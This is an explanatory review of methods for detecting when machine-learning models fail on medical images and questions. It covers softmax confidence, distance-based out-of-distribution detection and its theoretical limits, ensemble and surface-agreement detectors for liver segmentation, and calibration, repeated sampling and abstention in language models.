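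Their model explains why disagreement remains the weaker warning even in larger ensembles. Each member's raw score combines the true signal, ambiguity shared by all members, and the member's own noise. Averaging more members cancels the individual noise, so the remaining errors come increasingly from the shared ambiguity, which disagreement cannot measure. The simulation used no trained networks, and real ensembles may share errors in more complicated ways.

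### Three benchmarks from 2022 and 2023

By 2022 researchers had proposed many replacements for softmax confidence, but they had tested them in separate fields with different rules. Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to compare these methods on the same task, detecting failures, using familiar images, corrupted images, unseen subgroups and unknown classes. Softmax confidence performed best overall.

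Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores, including softmax, on six medical data sets. The images ranged from 28-pixel-wide pictures of colon tissue and kidney cells to chest X-rays reduced to 224 pixels and retinal photographs reduced to 512. The team trained each network five times and used dropout in training for every method, so that differences in training would not be mistaken for differences in the confidence scores.

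No score consistently beat softmax, and the main comparisons gave the same result with two other network designs. Ensembles of three networks raised accuracy, for example from 66.3% to 68.2% on the kidney cells, but their scores were not reliably better at detecting errors. AUROC was above 0.75 on every data set, which is far better than guessing. But on most of the data sets, a threshold that flagged 20% of correct predictions missed a large share of the errors.

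That study concentrated on familiar kinds of images. Bungert and colleagues added distribution shifts and compared nine scores on four biomedical tasks. The table gives AURC (average selective risk) in percent, where lower is better. The last column shows the best result among the nine scores in each condition.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Softmax averaged with dropout | Best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
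| Chest X-rays, familiar sources | 15.3 | 14.9 | 14.4 |
| Chest X-rays, new source | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Skin lesions, familiar | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Skin lesions, new hospital | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Skin lesions, new subtypes | 49.3 | 49.3 | 45.5 |
| Cell microscopy, familiar batches | 13.3 | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| Cell microscopy, new batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Lung nodules, familiar | 6.7 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
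| Lung nodules, new types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Softmax averaged with Monte Carlo dropout was the best method overall, but its lead was small. The type of test image mattered far more than the choice of score. For skin lesions, moving from familiar images to unseen subtypes raised the AURC from about half a percent to nearly 50%, and no score came close to preventing this increase.

The best method in one condition was often beaten in another. DeVries and Taylor's score, which a network learns during training, was best on the new skin subtypes but reached 51.4 on the new microscopy batches, far worse than plain softmax. Changing the training also improved some results on familiar images, including the 7.5 for cell microscopy. Since AURC reflects accuracy as well as ranking, that gain may have come partly from a better classifier. Bungert and colleagues concluded that the systems were not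 reliable enough for high-stakes clinical use.

### Agreement when the input changes slightly

Another idea is to alter the input slightly and check whether the model's answer changes. If turning an X-ray by two degrees changes the diagnosis, the original answer seems fragile. In 201 evaluations on three sets of everyday images and one of retinal scans, Kalita and Singh tested whether this check adds anything to softmax confidence.

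One study altered each image in six mild ways: a small rotation, more brightness, more contrast, noise, blur and file compression. Its consistency score gives equal weight to the share of alterations that left the predicted label unchanged and to how steady the model's confidence remained. On unaltered test images, the score detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of networks. For the main group of standard networks, its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax, a difference of 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

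The explanation starts from the margin. X-ray A has a margin of 1 between pneumonia and heart failure. If an alteration lowers the pneumonia score by 0.4 and raises the heart failure score by 0.4, pneumonia still wins, 2.6 to 2.4. If both scores move by 0.6, the label flips. Kalita and Singh proved that a flip always requires

margin ≤ √2 × size of the change in the raw scores

where the size is the square root of the summed squared changes. Whether a label flips therefore depends on the margin and on how far the scores move. The margin is already available from the original output. Checking agreement can add information only if wrong predictions move differently from right ones that started with the same raw scores.

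When Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar margins on ordinary images, the size of the movement barely separated right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.515. Label agreement was even less useful for detecting silent failures. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, its AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin.

Averaging the probabilities over altered images worked better than checking whether the labels agree. For 14 networks trained only on small photographs, averaging over mirror images and two-pixel shifts gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for softmax on the original image. Averaging and softmax tied at 0.865 in another group of 13 models, so this exception to the older benchmark results is not consistent.

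Agreement helps when something has distorted the original output. On images with added noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring was the most useful alteration because it removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Blurring alone gave an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. Agreement also helped detect many images that the researchers had deliberately altered to cause confident errors. At the smallest attack strength, it separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, while softmax scored 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

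However, developers need examples of the distortion in advance. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine agreement with softmax confidence and the margin. When the training included other types of noise, agreement improved AUROC on a new type by 0.067. When it included every other family of corruption but no noise, the gain was 0.002. On blurred images, adding agreement made the combined score worse by 0.046 when the training included no blur. A hospital could use this method for a scanner fault it has already seen, but has little reason to expect it to help with a new one.

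Wrong predictions can be stable, as the retinal scans show. Standard networks classified only 62% to 65% of the scans correctly, yet more than 91% of the predicted labels stayed the same when the scans were altered. One cause was that class frequencies differed between training and testing. Drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training images and a quarter of the test images. One network recognized 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers on the others were as stable as the rest of its predictions. Correcting the outputs for the new frequencies raised the share of drusen cases found from 14% to 53% on average across all the networks tested. This correction helps when a condition has become more common since training, but does little for a disease that stays rare.

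Altered images may be more useful for choosing what to test before deployment. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took images that 44 classifiers had labeled correctly and predicted which would be misclassified when photographed from a screen or a print. They ranked the images by the average probability of the correct class across 18 artificial corruptions. Under mild conditions, the riskiest 20% contained 67% of the later failures on screens and 45% of those on prints, compared with 58% and 36% when ranked by original confidence. The method requires the correct labels in advance, so it can't flag an error in a new patient's diagnosis.

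Softmax confidence also remains a strong starting point for methods that add other evidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) combines it with a measure of how typical the network's internal features for an image are of the predicted class. The combination matched or beat softmax alone in 382 of 385 tests on everyday images under distribution shift, although the gains were small for networks whose softmax confidence already separated errors from correct predictions well.

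## Distance from the training data as a warning

If a network gives an unfamiliar input a high score for the wrong class, its output probabilities contain no warning. Measuring how far the input is from the training data can trigger a warning even when softmax confidence is high.

### Features and distances

Researchers usually compare images by their feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a network passes to its last layer. Comparing pixels works poorly because shifting an X-ray slightly changes most of them without changing what it shows. In ViT-B/16, a widely used image network, the vector has 768 numbers, and the last layer computes each raw class score as a weighted sum of them. Two images with nearly the same feature vector therefore get nearly the same scores, however different they look to a person.

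The best-known measure is the Mahalanobis distance. A developer runs images with known labels through the network, averages the feature vectors in each class, and records how the vectors vary around those averages. For a new input:

squared distance = smallest value, over all classes c, of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here f is the input's feature vector and μ_c is the average feature vector for class c. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to differences in features that vary a lot in the known data. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input that differs from the average only on the first feature, by 10 units, has a squared distance of (10 ÷ 10)² = 1, while one that differs only on the second, by 4 units, has a squared distance of (4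 ÷ 1)² = 16. When features are correlated, an unusual combination of ordinary values also raises the distance.

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applies this measure to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The measure outperformed scores based on the network's output when the researchers changed the sampling rate, shuffled the channels or switched the reference electrode.

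The formula works best when the feature vectors of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the lengths of real feature vectors vary in ways that don't fit this assumption, which makes detection worse. They scale every vector to the same length before applying the formula.

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid assuming any shape. They store the training vectors and measure the distance from a new input to, say, the 100th closest.

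A third option is to measure only the residual, which is what remains of a feature vector after removing the main directions of variation. If the training vectors lie close to a flat sheet, the residual is the height above or below the sheet. *MaRS* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to residuals from medical images. Unusual images stood out most in the directions where normal residuals vary least, and those directions contribute little to the residual's overall length.

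### The wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither distance scores nor softmax confidence can reliably show whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A distance score measures whether the input produces unusual features. Softmax confidence measures how strongly the classifier favors one of its own classes over the others. Training a network only to separate those classes does not require it to learn the features that would distinguish them from anything else.

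In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of new ones correctly. It could tell cats from vehicles without learning the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, so when it was tested on photographs of dogs, their feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

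Even when the features differ, most of them may be irrelevant. Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to pick the most informative directions, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose the directions in advance without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

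They also tested several proposed remedies:

- **A larger network with more training data.** Even with the largest network, a classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, although their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might do somewhat better.
- **An extra class for "anything else."** They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice.
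- **Training the network to be unsure about outliers.** This improved detection on most tests, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of the familiar images.

Even the seemingly more principled approach of modelling the training data's probability distribution can misrank inputs. Suppose familiar inputs center on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, with the same spread. The best-fitting model centers on 0 and makes −2 and 2 equally improbable, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar. A model centered on −100 fits terribly but correctly ranks higher numbers as more suspicious. Choosing that model, however, requires knowing on which side of the familiar inputs the unfamiliar ones lie.

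The argument against a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input is convincing, but distance can still be useful because many unfamiliar inputs do have unusual features. Li and colleagues also point out that a hospital may prefer a model that works well on images from another hospital to one that only flags them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A model can handle unusual inputs well. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) trained a segmentation model to outline the prostate on MRI scans from one site. They measured its accuracy with the Dice score, which is 100 when the model's outline matches the reference exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. The model averaged 92.8 at the training site. It still averaged 89.0 at a second site, where the scanner had half the magnetic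 field strength and a different type of coil, the part that picks up the signal. At a third site, only the coil type differed, but the average was 18.0. Counting the differences in equipment would have ranked the second and third sites in the wrong order.

A model can also fail on an ordinary-looking scan. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) studied routine scans, mostly from the cancer center already using the model. The most common failure was leaving part of an enlarged left lobe out of the outline of the liver.

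The quality of the warning therefore depends heavily on what the distance measures. Joham and colleagues compared several options on 86 prostate scans from five new sites. The table gives the excess AURC, which is the AURC (average selective risk) minus that of a perfect ranking, so lower values are better. The risk for each scan is 1 minus its Dice score.

| What the distance describes | All sites ranked together | Each site ranked separately |
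|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| The area inside the model's outline | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| The same area, with the outline drawn on the image | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| The shape of the outline alone | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The whole-image distance mostly reflected which site a scan came from, so it helped rank difficult sites above easy ones but did little to identify bad outlines within a site. Distances that took the outline into account did much better, because they measured how far a case was from correctly outlined prostates. With so few scans, the difference between 3.0 and 2.8 is not meaningful.

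### Limits from learnability theory

Learnability theory studies whether any method could do a task reliably given enough training examples. Out-of-distribution detection is unusually hard because a detector learns only from familiar inputs. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) notes that the task can be treated as learning from positive examples alone, like learning what a cat is by seeing only cats.

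In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call the detection of unfamiliar inputs learnable if a single method's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, for every allowed pair of familiar and unfamiliar data sources. They proved that no method can do this if the unfamiliar inputs can be anything. One reason is that the same input could come from either source.

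Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can remain impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. In a simplified version of their argument, familiar inputs are spread over all the numbers between 0 and 1 except one, and every unfamiliar input is that missing number. Any finite training set leaves infinitely many numbers unseen, any of which could be the missing one. A detector that rejects every unseen number will also reject almost every new familiar input.

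They also calculated that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an error rate below α × (1 − α) in every case. With 10% unfamiliar inputs, that limit is 9%. A detector that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 10%, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than having no detector.

Detection becomes possible with further assumptions. If every unfamiliar input is at least a known distance from all familiar ones, a detector can use what is essentially a nearest-neighbour method, accepting any input closer than that distance to a training example and rejecting the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection is also possible without a known minimum distance if the probability distribution of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs is sufficiently smooth.

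These results help explain why detectors can do well on benchmarks whose unfamiliar images are clearly different. They are less reassuring for clinical edge cases, because nobody can check in advance that an unknown disease will differ clearly from the familiar ones, and a difference visible to a doctor can disappear in the feature vectors, as it did with the cats and dogs. Fang and colleagues concluded that developers need different detectors for different settings and should not expect one to work everywhere.

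### CANARY

Distance is usually worse than softmax confidence at catching wrong predictions. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at failure detection. In Shin and Kim's tests on shifted everyday images, softmax confidence from ViT-B/16 had an average failure-detection AUROC of 0.854. The Mahalanobis distance had 0.423 and a nearest-neighbour distance 0.494, both worse than guessing. The gap was much smaller in some other networks.

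The CANARY method supplements softmax confidence with distance from the training data, because softmax confidence can miss changes in an image's features. For any image, a small change to its 768 features raises softmax confidence fastest in one particular direction. Small changes at right angles to that direction barely affect confidence, and 767 of the 768 dimensions are at right angles to it.

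Distances along the features that separate the classes add little to softmax confidence, because those features already shape it. For example, when Shin and Kim used a distance score alone, comparing an image only with its predicted class, instead of with all the training images, improved the score by 5.6 AUROC points. When they combined the score with softmax confidence, the improvement shrank to about 0.2 points. They kept the comparison by class because it was more reliable on naturally unusual photographs.

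CANARY needs no further training of the network. It works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep the feature vectors of those it classifies correctly.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these vectors vary most and remove them. For ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
3. Store the residuals by class. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest one in the class that the network predicted.
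4. Convert the distance into a typicality score, the share of correctly classified validation images that were farther from their neighbours. Convert softmax confidence in the same way, using the share of those images whose confidence was no higher.
5. Combine the two shares with a weight w:

combined score = w × ln(softmax share) + (1 − w) × ln(typicality share)

Shin and Kim chose w using only ordinary validation images. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across their five main networks, so softmax confidence always had the larger weight.

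| | Softmax share | Typicality share | Score with w = 0.70 | Score with w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.60 | 0.02 | −1.53 | −0.68 |
| Image B | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Image A has a higher softmax confidence than image B but is very unlike the correctly classified images of its predicted class. CANARY ranks image A as much more doubtful than image B with a weight of 0.70, but as very slightly less doubtful with a weight of 0.95.

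Each of the five networks was evaluated on 77 shifted test sets. Of these, 75 came from applying 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, one contained natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers, and one contained drawings and other renditions. Across the 385 pairs of network and test set, CANARY won or tied in 382 on excess AURC, the main measure, and in 379 on AUROC. Many of the gains were tiny, as the average AUROCs show.

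| Network | Softmax confidence | CANARY | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

The largest gain in any group of tests was 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on the renditions. Averaged over all its tests, that network's AUGRC (average rate of silent failures) fell only from 15.5% to 15.3%, a change that a hospital would hardly notice.

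The stronger reason to use CANARY is that it rarely reduces performance. Its largest AUROC loss across the 385 settings was 0.0002, while TrustScore, an older method that also compares an image with its neighbours, lost up to 0.133. CANARY's gains depend on how well softmax confidence already separates errors from correct predictions, so a developer can also use ordinary validation images to estimate in advance whether it would help enough to justify adding it.

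Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an input that is typical of the wrong class. The malignant skin lesions that resembled benign ones were inputs of this kind, which may be common in medicine. Shin and Kim have not tested CANARY on medical images.

### Failure detection on liver scans

The liver study comes closer to clinical use because Bennett and colleagues evaluated a model already in use at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The study's scans came from 73 sites in 8 countries. The main test used one scan from each of 400 patients in the center's own database, and a second test used 100 patients whose scans came from elsewhere.

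Routine scans have no reference outlines, so three readers, two of them radiologists, graded the model's outlines from 1 to 5. A grade of 3 or less meant the outline needed major editing, defined as changes to at least 10% of the liver slices. An outline counted as a failure if at least two readers gave it 3 or less. The failures were 13 of the 400 internal outlines and 5 of the 100 external ones.

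The researchers described their six detectors as out-of-distribution methods but graded them on catching these failures. None of the detectors measures distance from the training data. Three use the network's output, and the other three compare the predictions of five networks.

| Detector | Failures caught (of 13 internal) | Acceptable internal outlines flagged | AUROC, internal | AUROC, external |
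|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 7 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Energy score (combines all the raw scores) | 4 | 15% | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Temperature scaling | 2 | 4% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 10 | 37% | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Overlap between the five outlines | 11 | 23% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Agreement between their surfaces | 13 | 12% | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The best detector calculates the share of surface points that match to within 2 mm for each pair of outlines. Two outlines of a large organ can overlap almost completely and still differ at the edge, where an editor would have to make changes.

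Disagreement between networks works better here than it did in the simulated classifiers, where it was the weaker warning. The networks can disagree at thousands of points in an outline, but only once on a diagnosis. The five liver networks also trained on different portions of the data, unlike those in a standard deep ensemble. The shape distance that Joham and colleagues used might not catch the liver failures, because an outline that omits part of an enlarged lobe could look like a normal liver.

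The perfect catch rate is based on only 18 failures. A detector that misses 15% of failures would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty. By the published rates, the best detector also flagged about 46 acceptable outlines along with the 13 internal failures, so roughly four in five of its alarms were false.

Setting the threshold was harder than ranking the scans. Bennett and colleagues used another 400 patients to find the threshold that maximized the share of failures caught minus the share of acceptable outlines flagged. At that threshold, the best detector raised an alarm whenever average surface agreement fell below 99.67%. It flagged 12% of acceptable outlines on internal scans but 23% on external ones.

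The definition of failure also changed between setting the threshold and testing it. One radiologist alone labelled the 400 scans used to set the threshold and marked 52 of them as failures, whereas a majority vote determined the failures in the test sets. The single radiologist was stricter, failing 10% of the internal test outlines and 12% of the external ones, compared with 3% and 5% by majority vote.

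To set its own threshold, a hospital would need examples of failures from its own patients. At the internal failure rate, experts would have to check about 1,500 scans to find 50 failures. Bennett and colleagues warn that the threshold may stop working well after a model update. If it did, the hospital would have to repeat the search.

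## Stated confidence and repeated sampling in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Many different sentences can express the same diagnosis, so nothing in this output corresponds exactly to the softmax confidence of a classifier, which picks from a fixed list of classes. Researchers mostly use four substitutes: token probabilities, confidence that the model states in words, agreement among repeated answers, and semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

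### Token probabilities

When a question has lettered options, the probabilities of the letters can serve as a confidence score, as class probabilities do. Confidence is harder to measure in free text because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Suppose a model would write "pulmonary embolism" with a probability of 40%, "a blood clot in the lung" with 35% and "pneumonia" with 25%. The first two answers are the same diagnosis, which has a total probability of 75%, but the most likely wording has a probability of only 40%.

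Some new models return only a probability for each answer option, with no text. One is Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Jev and 21 other model configurations on 8,742 medical questions, without letting any of them reason in writing first. Jev 1.13 gave 1,819 of its answers a probability of 100%, and 102 of those were wrong.

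The ranking depended on how the question was asked. Du and colleagues also asked Jev about each option separately ("Is appendicitis the correct diagnosis?") and rescaled the "yes" probabilities to add up to 1. Overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy among the 5% of answers with the highest probabilities rose from about 95% to over 99%. Among the top 25%, the gain was about 2.4 points for one version of Jev and 0.2 for the other. For D3-27B, an open model of the same type, the same change lowered accuracy in the top 20% from 97.9% to 91.5%.

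Much of Jev's success at high thresholds came from recognizing easy kinds of question. With separate questions and a threshold of 90%, two data sets on which Jev was already more than 94% accurate supplied 70% to 78% of the answers it kept, while MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level exam questions, supplied none. The ranking would probably be less useful in a clinic whose cases are all of one kind.

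### Confidence stated in words

People who use a chatbot usually can't see its token probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 questions to six models and asked each to rate its certainty in every answer from 0 to 100. The questions came from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, with 100 from each of 20 specialties.

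| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5, but it was overconfident. Calibration varied more by specialty than by model. The average calibration error was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 points for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. With 100 questions per specialty, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy an average error of 2 points or more, but it can't explain an error of 14.1 points.

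A model that always states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of 10 points because its stated confidence is too low. An error of that size therefore doesn't imply at least one confidently wrong recommendation in every ten decisions, though Boie and colleagues say it does.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) had two small models that answer questions about medical images answer every training question ten times. They then trained each model to state the share of its answers that were right. They repeated this with a black picture in place of each image, so that the model would learn to lower its confidence when it was less accurate without the image. The table shows MedGemma-4B before and after training.

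| Test set | Accuracy after training | Calibration error (points) | Failure-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 14.6 → 18.4 | 0.63 → 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 44.5 → 9.7 | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 65.6 → 18.4 | 0.49 → 0.51 |

On OmniMedVQA, the source of the training questions, the ranking of right answers above wrong ones became excellent, while calibration got slightly worse. On MedXpertQA, calibration improved greatly, but the ranking stayed no better than guessing. Stating less confidence on every question would be enough to produce the MedXpertQA result. No other method that Senoglu and colleagues tried could separate right from wrong answers on MedXpertQA either.

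### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

Language models usually choose each token at random, with more likely tokens chosen more often, so the same question can get different answers. If seven of eight answers name the same option, agreement is 88%. All eight come from one network, so they are even less independent than the members of a deep ensemble.

An evaluator has to group free-text answers by meaning before counting them. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses another language model to check each pair of answers for entailment, meaning that if the first answer is true, the second must be too. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. "Bacterial pneumonia" entails "pneumonia", but "pneumonia" doesn't entail "bacterial pneumonia", so they go into separate groups. The entropy formula then uses the share of answers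 in each group. Three invented sets of eight answers illustrate this.

| Case | Eight answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 "pulmonary embolism", 2 "a blood clot in the lung", 1 "PE", 2 "pneumonia" | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| B | 3 "pulmonary embolism", 2 "pneumonia", 2 "heart failure", 1 "asthma" | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| C | 3 "pulmonary embolism", 3 "a blood clot in the lung", 2 "PE" | 1.08 | 0 |

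In case A, six answers mean one thing and two mean another, so the semantic entropy is −(0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25) = 0.56. Cases A and B look equally uncertain from the wordings alone, but the model is much less sure of the diagnosis in case B. If the patient in case C has a torn aorta, all eight answers are wrong even though the semantic entropy is 0.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) compared several signals for the model Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and the medical part of MMLU-Pro, a broader benchmark. With lettered options, semantic entropy is the entropy of the votes. The table gives each signal's AUROC for detecting failures.

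| Signal | MedQA | MMLU-Pro medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability of the written answer | 0.400 | 0.474 |
| Stated confidence | 0.585 | 0.651 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is true | 0.602 | 0.644 |
| Agreement among eight answers | 0.677 | 0.698 |
| Entropy of eight answers | 0.681 | 0.703 |

Sampling repeated answers gave the best warning, but took eight times as much computation as generating one answer. The token probability of the whole text did worse than guessing.

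A wrong answer can also stay the same under small changes to the input. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, added slight noise to the inputs of three open models and measured how far their internal states moved. They moved about as much on 40 factual questions that GPT-4.1-mini had confidently answered wrong as on 40 it had confidently answered right. This is weak evidence, because the errors came from a different model than the three tested with noise. It is consistent with the retinal scan results, where altering the images rarely changed a wrong label.

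### When the right answer is missing

Exam questions list the right answer among their options, but a patient may have a disease that nobody has considered. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *When Confidence Fails* by replacing the right option in 500 MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." The table shows results for four of the five models. It gives confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a stated confidence above 80%, as a share of all questions.

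| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Stated confidence on original questions | Abstained after removal | Stated confidence after removal | Confident errors after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

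GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, with an expected calibration error of 4 points, yet it abstained only half as often as GPT-4o when the right answer was removed. Its confidence did fall on those questions. About 23% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 80%, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's, so flagging answers at or below 80% would catch most of GPT-5's errors but less than a third of GPT-4o's. It would probably also flag many of GPT-5's right answers, because the model's average confidence on the original questions was barely above 80%.

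The fifth model, LLaMA-3-8B, abstained on 15.6% of the questions and stated an average confidence of 97%. Its token probability for the chosen option averaged 28%, compared with 25% for an even split among four options. A user who saw only the stated confidence could not have known how close the options were.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also kept the answer options unchanged and added warnings to the prompt, such as a note that the clinical details might be incomplete. Stated confidence barely changed, which they regard as a failure. But the questions were complete and accuracy barely changed either, so keeping the same confidence was arguably correct. The removal test also has a problem, because a model could decide that the right answer is not listed and still reject the abstention option, since the question does contain enough information.

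Du and colleagues replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 questions about clinical judgment. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 model configurations. Gemma4-31B dropped from 82.3% to 65.9%, Qwen3.8-27B from 78.6% to 68.4%, and Jev 1.14 from 77.7% to 66.3%. Even on questions they had originally answered correctly, these three models chose "none of the above" only 71% to 73% of the time.

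In a separate test, Du and colleagues left the right answer in place and added an option to abstain. Jev abstained on about 4% of questions, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose by at most half a percentage point. Okutomi got a much stronger effect by instructing GPT-4.1-mini to abstain on questions too vague to answer responsibly. On 532 yes-or-no facts, confident errors fell from 21.1% of all questions to 2.8%, but the model answered only 43% of the questions, and a quarter of those answers were wrong.

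A legal test shows how the same weakness could put a wrong citation into a court filing. When a court cites an earlier case, it often summarizes the holding, the point of law the case decided. In the CaseHOLD benchmark, a model reads the passage with that summary hidden and chooses among five candidates. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) added a sixth option, "none," and replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of 5,314 items.

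| Model | Picked a wrong holding when none was right | Abstained when the right holding was present |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Before the main test, Demir ran a pilot on 1,000 items in which GPT-6 Luna also stated its confidence. When no holding was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. These confidences were far too high but still useful for ranking answers. Treating every answer with a stated confidence below 0.90 as an abstention reduced the wrong picks to about the same level as when Demir let a second model veto answers. Finding such a threshold requires items with known answers.

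Comparing two different models also helped. Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when pplx-decider, a Perplexity model that returns option probabilities, agreed with it. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, but the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

These tests do not cover the strongest models of late 2026 at full reasoning effort. The text-writing models in Demir's study cost less than a dollar per 1,000 questions. They ran at the lowest reasoning setting above none, except for GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning setting. More reasoning might help, but Demir notes that AbstentionBench, an earlier benchmark of 20 data sets, found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

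### Unanimous wrong answers

Repeated sampling gives no warning when a model makes the same mistake every time. Wang and colleagues studied this problem in a published question-answering system running on Qwen3-8B. In each round, the system generates eight answers with reasons. If the answers differ, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and tries again, stopping when all eight agree or after eight rounds. From the second round on, the prompt includes an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy," so some of the later agreement may come from the instruction rather than the evidence.

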